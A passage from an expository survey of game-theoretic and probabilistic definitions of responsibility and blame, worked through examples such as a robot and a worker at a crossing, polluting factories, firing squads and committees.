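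As with the every-strategy test, the verdict depends on which strategies the investigator admits. If the investigator admits only strategies in which workers wait after a horn, the robot could have guaranteed a safe crossing, so it is responsible too.

### Forward, strategic and causal responsibility

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) represent games as trees. Each fork belongs to one agent or to chance, and each path from the root to a tip is a complete record of play. Their definitions apply to groups of agents, including groups of one.

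A group is *forward responsible* for an outcome if its members, acting together, can guarantee from the start that the outcome will not occur. It is *strategically backward responsible* on a particular record if, at some point on that record, it could still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew. It is *causally backward responsible* if it could have avoided the outcome against the particular strategies the others were following. Each definition also requires that no smaller group within it has the same power. For a single agent, strategic backward responsibility is the same as the guarantee test, and causal backward responsibility is the same as passive responsibility.

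One of their examples involves three guards. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a second, already loaded gun. Guard 2 cannot tell whether guard 1 has loaded the gun, while guard 3 sees everything. Before anyone moves, no guard alone can save the prisoner, but guard 3 and either of the others can do so together.

Suppose guard 1 loads, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 fires. Guard 3 is strategically responsible because, when his turn came, he could have prevented the outcome by not firing. This holds whatever the investigator might learn about the other guards' strategies.

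Guard 1 could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, since guard 3 had his own gun. Whether guard 1 is causally responsible depends on guard 3's strategy. If guard 3 would have fired regardless, loading the gun made no difference. But guard 3 may have been a junior who wanted to impress the others by finishing a job they had botched, and who would have held his fire if guard 1 had not loaded and guard 2 had not fired. In that case, guard 1 could have saved the prisoner by leaving the gun unloaded. The guarantee test gives a firm answer about guard 3, but it clears guard 1 even if his loading the gun led guard 3 to shoot.

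Baier and colleagues prove that a strategically responsible group always contains a causally responsible one, for any agent strategies that fit the record. So an agent that could have guaranteed a better outcome is certain to be passively responsible. But an agent can be passively responsible without having been able to guarantee a better outcome, as guard 1 shows. An investigator concerned with passive responsibility can therefore rely on the guarantee test to show that an agent is responsible, but not to show that it isn't.

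They also prove that, if no agent forgets what it has seen and done, a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group on every record that ends in the outcome, and no smaller group does. A designer can use this result to find out in advance who will be responsible if something goes wrong.

Checking whether a given group is responsible in any of the three senses takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. In the crossing with four signals, more than 67 million of the worker's strategies fit a complete record, but the tree has at most $4^4 = 256$ complete records. The investigator can work back from the tips of the tree, marking the positions from which an agent could have guaranteed safety. The check for causal responsibility is just as fast, but it requires everyone's strategies, which she doesn't know.

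Because the test requires full control, it tends to pick out whoever moved last. In another of their examples, three accident victims need help and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Bystanders 1 and 3 help, bystanders 2 and 4 do not, and a victim dies. Only bystander 4 is strategically responsible, because she could see that the last victim's survival depended on her. Bystander 2 would also have saved that victim by helping, if bystander 3 had still helped too. But she is not responsible under the test, because she could hope that bystanders 3 and 4 would help the two remaining victims.

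The verdict can also depend on when the model begins. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe how an uncle of one of them braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. The uncle could have guaranteed that there would be no collision by driving on, and the lorry driver could not have guaranteed it at that moment, so the uncle alone is responsible. If the model began a minute earlier, the lorry driver could have kept a safer distance and might also be responsible.

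### What the agent has to know

An agent may have had an action that was certain to prevent the outcome but no way of knowing which action it was. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) therefore count an ability only if the agent could exercise it with the information it had. They require the agent's strategy to be *uniform*, meaning that it prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart.

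Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with drawing straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one so that Bob cannot see which is which, and Bob takes the left or the right. Suppose he takes the left and loses. Alice had already arranged the straws, so taking the right would have won. But to guarantee a win, Bob would have needed to take the straw on the right in one arrangement and the one on the left in the other, and he could not tell the arrangements apart. No uniform strategy guarantees a win, so he is not responsible for losing.

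The worker at the crossing is still responsible under this condition. Waiting was safe whether or not the horn sounded, so he could have guaranteed his safety without knowing if it had. He would be responsible even if he were wearing ear defenders and could not hear the horn.

Defining exactly when an agent knows how to do something is harder. Naumov and Tao show that it is too strict to work backwards and require the agent to know, at every step, which action comes next in a winning plan. In their example, an agent can choose to enter a stage where she will lose track of her position. She knows before she enters that, whatever she does there, she will come out at a point where she recognises her surroundings and knows how to get the result she wants. Under the step-by-step definition, she has no winning strategy because she is confused in the middle stage, even though her confusion cannot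 prevent her from getting that result.

The knowledge condition can also excuse too much. Baier and colleagues describe a firing squad of ten marksmen who know that exactly one rifle holds a live bullet, but not which one. The man with the live bullet fires and the prisoner dies. He could have saved the prisoner by holding his fire, whatever the other nine did, but he didn't know this because the bullet might have been in someone else's rifle. He is therefore causally but not strategically responsible, and only the ten marksmen together are strategically responsible. A test based on dominance would not excuse him, because he could tell that holding his fire could only help the prisoner.

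### Responsibility gaps

The main objection to the guarantee test is that often nobody could have guaranteed anything. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories, A and B, on a river whose fish die if 15 kg of a pollutant enters the water. If A has 20 kg to dispose of and B has 10 kg, and both dump it, only A is responsible, because only A could have guaranteed the fish's survival by holding back. If each has 10 kg and both dump it, both are responsible, because either could have kept the total below 15 kg.

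Now suppose each factory has 20 kg, so either alone can kill the fish. The next table adds the passive test to their analysis for the case where B sees what A has done before deciding.

| Who dumps | Guarantee test, simultaneous choice | Guarantee test, B sees A's choice | Passive test, B sees A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | nobody | nobody | A, if B would still have held back |
| B only | nobody | B | B |
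| Both | nobody | nobody | A, if B would then have held back |

When the factories choose at the same time, neither can guarantee anything, so nobody is ever responsible for the dead fish. When B chooses second, this responsibility gap shrinks to the two cases in which A dumps. The last column shows the familiar problem of an unknown strategy.

The top row is hard to accept. Factory A released enough pollutant to kill the fish and B released none, yet nobody is responsible under the guarantee test, because B might have released its pollutant too. If the factories chose simultaneously, the investigator has all the information needed, but the test does not use it. B could not react to A, so the record shows that B would have held back whatever A did, and that A would have saved the fish by holding back as well.

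Active responsibility covers that row without more information about B. A made the fish's death certain by dumping 20 kg, and the death was avoidable. But some gaps remain even when the investigator uses both tests. In an example from Jiang and Naumov's work on gaps and diffusion, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition whose rules require a man and a woman from each team to wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate. Ann comes in red, Bob in white and Charles in blue, so the judges disqualify them. None of the three could have guaranteed a match alone, and none made a mismatch certain by their own choice of colour.

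The guarantee test also leaves a gap in the version of the crossing where the worker moves first. He stepped in and the robot drove on. Staying back would not have guaranteed his safety, because the robot might have cut the corner and clipped him. Braking would not have guaranteed it either, because he might have frozen. The test therefore holds neither responsible, although each had an option that might well have prevented the collision.

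Such gaps are hard to avoid. In a procedure with two possible results, Naumov and Tao call an agent a *dictator* at some point if it can guarantee either result from there. They call the procedure an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it passes a point where some agent is a dictator. They prove that, when everyone has full information, such a procedure never leaves a gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In one of their examples, a dean may settle a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority. The dean is responsible for the result even when the committee decides it, and no member of the committee ever is. With incomplete information, the class of procedures without gaps lies strictly between the classes defined by two variants of elected dictatorship.

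The original crossing is an elected dictatorship because the worker can step out or wait after either signal. As a result, someone is always responsible under the guarantee test, and that person is always the worker.

The theorem is less discouraging for accident investigators than it sounds, because it requires someone to be responsible whichever result occurs. Under the American rule for launching certain nuclear missiles, the president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, since any of them could have stopped it, but nobody is responsible if the missiles aren't launched. An investigator concerned only with launches would find no gap. Similarly, neither of the factories with 10 kg each is a dictator when they choose simultaneously, but somebody is responsible whenever the fish die.

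### Holding a group responsible

One reply is to look for a group that could have guaranteed a better outcome, even if none of its members could have done so alone. If nothing is left to chance, each avoidable outcome has at least one group responsible for it, because all the agents together could have prevented it.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the death of a king as an example. Four community leaders, North, East, West and South, visit him carrying pills. North has 1 gram of poison and East has 3. West has 3 grams of an antidote and South has 5, but the antidote is poisonous too. Each gram of one cancels a gram of the other, and 4 leftover grams of either will kill him. North and East reach the king's cup before West and South, and nobody sees what anyone else does. All four drop in their pills, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

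No leader acting alone could have guaranteed his survival. Four minimal groups could have done so: North with South, East with South, West with South, and North with East and West. For instance, West and South only had to agree that West would use his pill and South would keep his, which is safe whatever North and East have done.

However, the investigator does not need to consider groups to find someone responsible here. The leaders could not react to one another, so the investigator can hold their recorded moves fixed. The king would have lived if West had kept his pill, leaving 5 grams of antidote against 4 of poison, or if South had kept his, leaving 3 grams against 4. The record alone is therefore enough to prove that West and South are each passively responsible. North and East are not, because if either alone had held back, even more antidote would have been left over.

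The definitions of group ability also differ. Yazdanpanah and colleagues require each member to act on what that member knows, whereas Baier and colleagues let members pool their knowledge, so that the group can tell two situations apart if any member can. Pooling gives a group abilities that its members might have had no way to use at the time, so an investigator would have to ask whether the members could have talked to one another.

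Membership of a responsible group can also mean very little. In an example from Baier and colleagues, eleven people vote in secret and candidate A loses by four votes to seven. Any six voters could have guaranteed A's victory by voting for A, so every group of six is strategically responsible for the defeat, including many groups that contain people who voted for A. If the investigator takes the votes as given, the responsible groups are only pairs of people who voted for the other candidate, since two of them could have changed the result. This is a much better answer, but it requires the investigator to know how the others voted.

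Jiang and Naumov worry that group responsibility encourages a "circle of blame", in which each member blames the others. They prefer to look for an individual who is responsible for the gap itself.

### Responsibility for the gap

An agent is *second-order responsible* for an outcome if nobody is responsible for it in the ordinary way and the agent could have guaranteed that it would not occur without someone being responsible. When factory B sees what A has done, the gap consists of the two cases in which A dumps. A is second-order responsible in both, because if A had not dumped, B would have been responsible for any dead fish.

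If nobody is second-order responsible either, the investigator can look for an agent who could have prevented that, and so on. Jiang and Naumov add a factory C, which also has 20 kg and chooses last. Seven of the eight possible combinations of choices kill the fish:

| Who dumps | Combinations | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 1 | C | first |
| B, and perhaps C, but not A | 2 | B | second |
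| A, and perhaps others | 4 | A | third |

In every row, the responsible factory is the first one to dump, which seems right. This process provably always ends. If $n$ agents each act once in a fixed sequence and an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one of them is responsible at order $n$ or lower.

The same idea works for the crossing where the worker moves first, although he may act twice there. If he had stayed back, the robot would have been responsible for any collision, because it could have passed him safely. If the robot had braked, the worker would have been responsible for any collision, because he could have kept walking. Each could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible, so both are second-order responsible. This closes the gap, and the investigator still doesn't need to know whether the worker would have frozen.

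But guaranteeing that somebody will be responsible for a harm is different from preventing the harm. Jiang and Naumov suggest an everyday case of second-order responsibility, in which a conference chair assigns nobody to review a paper. Suppose the chair instead assigns it to someone who has not answered an email in years. The reviewer can guarantee a review by writing one, so if none arrives, he is responsible and the chair is not. Everyone who knows the reviewer could have predicted that he wouldn't write one, but the definition does not take that likelihood into account.

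### Deciding in order

Designers can sometimes close a responsibility gap by making agents decide in turn instead of simultaneously. If Ann chooses her costume first, then Bob and then Charles, each man can guarantee a match by copying Ann's colour. Both men are therefore responsible for any mismatch, and each may leave it to the other to prevent one. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion* of responsibility. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch, because she can match either man and neither of them could have guaranteed a match.

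Changing the order of the decisions does not always close the gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board decides first and refuses, neither could have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused even if the board had agreed, and the governor had no power to overrule the board. The same gap appears if the governor decides first.

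Checking a large procedure for gaps can be very difficult. Suppose a formula describes which combinations of actions are acceptable. To show that there is no gap, one must show that for every unacceptable combination there is an agent with an action that would have produced an acceptable combination for every response from the agents who decide later. Complexity theorists put questions with these three layers ("for every", "there is", "for every") in the class $\Pi_3$, and they generally expect each extra layer to make the hardest cases harder.

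| Question about a procedure with a fixed order | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there never a gap? | $\Pi_3$-complete |
| Is there never diffusion? | $\Pi_2$-complete |
| Is there never either? | $\Pi_2$-complete |
| Is somebody always responsible at order $d$ or below? | $\Pi_{2d+1}$-complete |

The third row is surprising because checking for both faults at once belongs to a lower class than checking for gaps alone. In the last row, each further order of responsibility adds two layers. Under the theorem about $n$ agents, the answer is always yes by order $n$, so the hard question is whether a lower order is enough.

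These results apply to whole procedures that are described compactly. If a designer can list every combination of actions, a program can check for gaps in time polynomial in the length of the list. The list has eight entries for three factories, but over a billion for thirty. An investigator explaining one accident has an easier task than the designer, because she only has to check the agents on a single record.

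She cannot change the order of decisions after the event, but she may discover that she had assumed the wrong one. If Bob saw Ann's costume before he dressed, he could have guaranteed a match after all.

None of these replies makes the robot at the original crossing responsible. The worker could have guaranteed safety alone, so a group that includes the robot is not minimal. Since the worker is responsible, there is no gap for the robot to be responsible for, and the two already decide in order. The robot is still not responsible even if it is certain that this worker would have stopped for a horn. Closing every gap would not answer the objection that the test wrongly clears someone.

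### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it

The tests so far depend on what an agent could have prevented or forced. Karimian and colleagues instead identify the moves that contributed to the outcome. They start at the step where the outcome came about and look for the smallest sets of moves at that step that would have been enough to produce it if everyone else had done nothing. Then they trace back through the earlier moves that made those moves possible or effective. An agent is causally responsible in their sense if it made one of the moves in such a chain.

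For example, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. It takes two of Suzy's small stones to break it, but only one of Billy's. If Suzy's second throw and Billy's throw come at the same step, each is enough to break the bottle, so there are two chains and both children are causally responsible. Neither is passively responsible, because the other's throw would have broken the bottle anyway. If Suzy breaks it first and Billy throws afterwards, his throw belongs to no chain.

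They compare this notion with passive responsibility, which they call "strategic". (For a single agent, Baier and colleagues call the same thing "causal", so the two papers use these words in nearly opposite ways.) Their poisoning case separates the two:

| | Contributed to the attempted murder | Could have prevented it, given the others' strategies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers, as a group | yes | yes | yes |
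| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

Neither kind of responsibility implies the other. The guard did not contribute, because doing nothing never counts as a cause in this model. Only the killers are responsible under the stricter notion, which requires both kinds.

Under the combined notion, the detective can find out who contributed from the record and the rules for how moves change the world, but to find out who could have prevented the attempt, she also needs the second killer's strategy. With the guarantee test, she would not need that strategy. The waiter could not have guaranteed prevention while either killer was able to serve the drink, and the guard could have stepped in each time someone tried. She would reach the same verdicts on both of them from the footage alone, although the waiter would now be cleared because of what the killers could have done, whether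 or not they planned to do it.

At the crossing, the worker's step caused the collision, and the robot, which stayed silent, did nothing. The robot therefore cannot bear combined responsibility, whatever the worker would have done if it had sounded its horn. This verdict doesn't depend on knowing the worker's strategy, but the same reasoning excuses every failure to warn. It also excuses the guard, even though a guard's job is to intervene.

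### The demand for certainty

A guarantee has to work every time. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes a health adviser choosing among three treatments that carry a 55%, 30% or 10% chance of death. None guarantees survival, so an adviser who picks the most dangerous one is not responsible under the guarantee test. But Gladyshev and colleagues think the adviser is to blame for not choosing the safest.

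The uncertainty in their example comes from the treatments, but the same problem arises when it comes from another agent's strategy. Suppose that ninety-nine workers in a hundred would stop for a horn and the other one would be startled by it. The robot still cannot guarantee a safe crossing, so under the test it is not responsible if it stays silent. The result would be the same if only one worker in a hundred would stop.

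## Weighing the possible strategies by probability

The investigator can assign a probability to each strategy the worker might have had. This distinguishes a site where 99 workers in 100 would stop for a horn from one where only 1 in 100 would. The approach treats another agent's strategy as one more unknown fact, like a patient's blood pressure, and defines blame as an average over the possibilities, so the verdict is a number between 0 and 1.

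Suppose the probabilities at the crossing are as follows:

| Worker's strategy (after horn / after silence) | Probability | If the robot stays silent | If the robot sounds its horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait/wait | 0.50 | no collision | no collision |
| wait/step | 0.30 | collision | no collision |
| step/wait | 0.05 | no collision | collision |
| step/step | 0.15 | collision | collision |

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

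Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with cases where nothing is unknown. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have, but any of them would have become decisive if five others had switched. The *degree of responsibility* of an action for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. It is 1 for each winning voter in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. An action that did not cause the outcome has degree 0. The three men who pushed a car off a cliff, when two would have been enough, each have degree 1/2, so the measure covers a case in which the passive and active tests found nobody responsible. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility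 for Formal Verification and Beyond*, it matches the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

The *degree of blame* is the expected degree of responsibility. List the situations $s$ that the agent considers possible before acting, give each a probability $\Pr(s)$, and write $dr_s(a,\varphi)$ for the degree of responsibility that action $a$ would have for outcome $\varphi$ in situation $s$. Then

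$$\text{blame}(a,\varphi)=\sum_s \Pr(s)\, dr_s(a,\varphi).$$

A situation includes both the facts and the rules by which the world works, so it can include another agent's strategy.

In a firing squad where one of ten rifles holds a live bullet and the rest hold blanks, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who fires the live bullet while certain that it is a blank has no blame.

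Because the degree of blame is an average, different situations can produce the same value. Two children who know that their stones will hit a bottle together, when one would be enough, are each certain to be partly responsible, and each has a degree of blame of 1/2. A child who throws alone and thinks the bottle is equally likely to be intact or already broken also has a degree of blame of 1/2, but will be either fully responsible or not responsible at all.

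At the crossing, the robot's silence has degree of responsibility 1 if the worker's strategy is wait/step and 0 otherwise, so its degree of blame is the probability of wait/step, 0.30. This calculation treats the worker's strategy as part of the background. If the investigator instead treated the worker's response to the horn as something that could change, silence would have degree of responsibility 1/2 against step/step, because changing that response would make the horn effective, and the degree of blame would be 0.375. Keeping the strategy in the background agrees better with the passive test, which holds it fixed.

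### Before and after the collision

The 0.30 is the probability, before the encounter, that silence will lead to a collision that the horn would have prevented. After the collision, only wait/step and step/step remain. They had a combined probability of 0.45, so the probability that the horn would have prevented the collision is now

$$\frac{0.30}{0.45}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the spraying costs him an expected $30. If the neighbour then catches a cold, the probability that he would not have caught it without the spraying is one third, which suggests damages of $100.

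A different calculation compares the risk of a collision under the robot's two options. The probability is 0.45 if the robot stays silent and 0.20 if it sounds the horn, so silence raises the risk by 0.25. This is less than 0.30 because the horn would cause a collision with a step/wait worker, and the worker is of this type with probability 0.05. In the insecticide example, spraying never prevents a cold, so the two calculations give the same figure.

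| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | Before the encounter, how likely was a collision that the horn would have prevented? |
| 2/3 | Now that they have collided, how likely is it that the horn would have prevented it? |
| 0.25 | How much riskier was silence than the horn? |

The two thirds is how confident the investigator should be that the robot is responsible on the passive test. It is not the robot's share of the responsibility, because on that test the robot is either responsible or not. Whether two thirds is confident enough depends on the standard of proof.

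If every admissible strategy has a positive probability, the robot is responsible under the at-least-one test whenever the probability that the accusation is true is above 0, and under the every-strategy test only when it is 1. Using the probability itself, the investigator can distinguish the cases in between. For example, if only one in a thousand workers who step out after silence would have waited after a blink of the status light, the probability is 0.001 that the robot should have blinked it, and the investigator can ignore the accusation.

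### The cost of the alternative

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base blame on the difference in risk. For an action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, let

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a)-\Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a')\big).$$

They reduce this if the alternative would have cost more. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death, even though $\delta$ is 1. Write $c(a)$ for the expected cost of $a$, and choose a number $N$ larger than the cost of any available action. The *degree of blameworthiness* of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

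$$db_N(a,a',\varphi)=\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),0)}{N}.$$

The overall degree of blameworthiness of $a$ is the largest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose sounding the horn carries a penalty of 2 units for noise and staying silent carries none. The robot could also stop short of the crossing, which carries a penalty of 6 units for delay but prevents every collision.

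| Alternative to silence | Reduction in risk | Extra cost | Blameworthiness, $N=10$ | Blameworthiness, $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound the horn | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Stop | 0.45 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.423 |

Raising $N$ from 10 to 100 changes the main complaint against the robot from not sounding its horn to not stopping, because a larger $N$ gives cost less weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective, so two investigators who agree about every probability can still disagree about what the robot should have done.

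Blameworthiness in this sense depends only on what the agent could expect before it acted. If we ignore cost and the horn is the only alternative, a robot that stays silent has a blameworthiness of 0.25 whether or not it hits the worker. The formula also gives the health adviser, who was not responsible under the guarantee test, a blameworthiness of 0.45 (0.55 minus 0.10) if the treatments cost the same.

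If the investigator uses the record to update the probabilities before applying the formula, the robot's blameworthiness rises to two thirds. The update rules out the step/wait worker, so a collision is now certain if the robot stays silent and has probability one third if it sounds the horn. As with excuses, the investigator should judge the robot's choice by what was possible before the encounter, and so use the earlier probabilities.

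### When everyone expects the others to act

A person's action may not change the risk of an outcome if somebody else is ready to bring it about. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith. If the poison is certain to work and Black would have succeeded with probability $p$, Jones's blameworthiness is $1-p$, leaving cost aside. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that it falls to 0 when $p$ is 1, but point out that real cases rarely involve such certainty.

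Two assassins shoot the same victim, each certain that the other will fire. If blame requires raising the probability of death, neither is blameworthy, and nobody is responsible for the killing. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) rejects this result.

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed asking instead whether an agent minimised the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers shows that this can go wrong too. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. He turns on a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. His action causes the explosion only if his partner leaves the first switch off, which has probability 0.4. If he had left his own switch off, there would have been a 0.6 probability that his partner turned the first one on. In that case an extra detonator would have worked, and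 his inaction would have counted as one of several causes. So turning on his switch minimises the probability that he causes the explosion, although it raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

Beckers therefore puts the probability of the outcome first and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties. The man with the switch is responsible because he made the explosion more likely. The two assassins who shoot are responsible because each could have avoided causing the death without making the death more likely. This approach handles both examples, but the investigator needs a theory of causation as well as the probabilities.

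### Blaming a group

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) consider a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does the same, and the fish die. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, because holding back would almost certainly have made no difference. Their beliefs were not unreasonable either, since they turned out to be correct.

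Friedenberg and Halpern compare what happened with what the group could have arranged. Let $\mathcal{E}_1$ be the actual probabilities of how everyone will behave, and $\mathcal{E}_2$ the probabilities after some attempt at coordination, such as installing sensors or fining people who overfish. The blameworthiness of a group $G$ relative to that attempt is

$$gb_N(G,\mathcal{E}_1,\mathcal{E}_2,\varphi)=\delta_{\mathcal{E}_1,\mathcal{E}_2,\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(G,\mathcal{E}_2)-c(G,\mathcal{E}_1),0)}{N},$$

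where $\delta$ is the reduction in risk and $c(G,\mathcal{E})$ is what it costs the group to bring about $\mathcal{E}$ and act under it. The group's overall blameworthiness is the largest value that any feasible attempt gives. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is so expensive that this is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on a system of fines, it may be high.

They divide the blame using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when that member joins, taken over every possible order in which members could join one at a time. This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, members' names make no difference, and a member's share never falls when the amount they add to every group increases.

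If we ignore costs, the robot at the crossing could have lowered the risk from 0.45 to 0.20 by sounding its horn, and the worker could have lowered it to 0 by deciding to wait whatever happened. The robot alone has a group blameworthiness of 0.25, the worker alone has 0.45, and both together have 0.45. The robot adds 0.25 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. Averaging over the two orders gives the robot a share of 0.125 and the worker a share of 0.325. Under the guarantee test, the robot had no responsibility, even as part of a group.

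Some philosophers doubt that blame always divides this way. Friedenberg and Halpern cite one who compares a group to a stew, in which no ingredient accounts for a definite share of the flavour.

There is also the problem of whose beliefs to use for a group. They describe a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. Member 1 thought that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that each member who applied social pressure would raise everyone's chance by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100, and that switching her own vote would cost 2,000. The others had the same beliefs, except as shown:

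| Member | Vote | Difference from member 1 | Committee's blameworthiness | Member's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | no | switching her own vote would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | no | pressure adds 3 points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | no | pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | no | colleagues have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
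| 6 | yes | none, apart from her vote | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 6 bears some blame even though she voted yes, because she could have put pressure on the others. The committee's blameworthiness for the failed bill ranges from 0.157 to 0.560, depending on which member's beliefs and costs the investigator adopts. The shares in the last column don't add up to any of the totals, because each comes from a different calculation. To make them add up, the investigator has to use one set of beliefs and costs for everyone.

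Researchers can also apply the Shapley value to strategies they already know. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two vehicles that approach a snowy junction without braking. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The first receives 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24, because the first was more able to stop. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have collided even if both had braked.

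At the crossing, Mu and Najib's formula splits responsibility equally between the robot and the worker if the worker's strategy was wait/step, and assigns all of it to the worker if it was step/step. The investigator doesn't know which strategy the worker had, but she can weight the two results by their probabilities, two thirds for wait/step and one third for step/step. The robot's expected share is then one third and the worker's is two thirds. Mu and Najib do not calculate these expected shares.

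### Whose probabilities count

Suppose the robot wrongly believed that horns tend to startle people, and had the probabilities of wait/step and step/wait the wrong way round. Its beliefs give quite different results:

| | Correct probabilities | Robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if silent | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Risk with horn | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Expected responsibility before the encounter | 0.30 | 0.05 |
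| Probability after the collision that the horn would have prevented it | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Blameworthiness of silence, ignoring cost | 0.25 | 0 |

Given its beliefs, the robot did the right thing, and sounding the horn would have been blameworthy. But those beliefs are irrelevant to whether the horn would have stopped this worker. To estimate the probability that it would have, the investigator should use the best evidence available to her, which gives two thirds.

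Blameworthiness is harder, because it concerns the robot's choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent's actual beliefs are not always the right ones to use. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor may think a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warnings. In such cases, they recommend using the probabilities the agent should have had. Chockler and Halpern add a third candidate, the probabilities after the event, and note that different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant.

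If the robot ignored reliable data about how workers respond to horns, its blameworthiness should be 0.25. But it may have learned about horns at another site, where they did startle people, and its owner may have moved it without telling it that the workers here were different. In that case, its belief was reasonable given the evidence it had, and there is a stronger case for blaming the owner. The investigator can make the same calculation for the owner's decision, using what the owner should have known.

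Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply a standard of this kind to AI systems that can refer a difficult decision to a person. If the system decides a case itself and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible even when the person would have made the same mistake, because the AI should always consider that asking for help might reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a robot that failed to warn a step/step worker would be responsible for hitting him, although the horn would have made no difference. That is a reasonable criticism of how the robot behaved, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the robot could have prevented the collision.

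### Where the probabilities could come from

The obvious objection is that nobody has a defensible set of probabilities for a stranger's strategies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede much of this, saying that agents do not start with complete probabilities, that constructing them takes a lot of computation, and that people will disagree about what a reasonable person would believe.

Giving each strategy the same probability does not solve the problem. At the crossing, each strategy would have probability 0.25, so the risk would be 0.5 whether the robot stayed silent or sounded the horn, and its blameworthiness for staying silent would be 0. An investigator who adopts equal probabilities because she knows nothing about workers has in effect assumed that sounding the horn does not reduce the risk.

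However, she often needs much less than a complete set. To find the probability that the horn would have prevented the collision, she needs only the relative probabilities of the two strategies that fit what happened. If wait/step is twice as likely as step/step, that probability is two thirds, however likely the other two strategies are. Even if she is confident only that most workers who step out after silence would have stopped for a horn, she can conclude that the probability is above one half.

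An agent's reputation can supply some of the missing information. Beckers varies the case of the two assassins so that one is reliable and the other almost never shoots, but this time both fire. The reliable assassin bears more responsibility, because he could expect the victim to survive if he did not shoot, while his partner could expect the victim to die anyway. If the reliable one fires nine times in ten and the other once in ten, and each shot is certain to kill, the reliable assassin raised the probability of death by 0.9 and his partner by only 0.1. Beckers cites experiments in which people made similar judgements. An uncomfortable consequence is that a killer can reduce his share of the blame by choosing a more dependable accomplice.

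Where reputation gives no guidance, the investigator can use a standard of reasonable belief. For example, the site's safety manual might include a rule that operators should assume most people stop for a horn, and the investigator can hold the robot to that assumption. This is a sensible way to judge the robot's choice, since the manual was available beforehand. But the assumption may be false of this worker, so the standard is a poor substitute for evidence about him.

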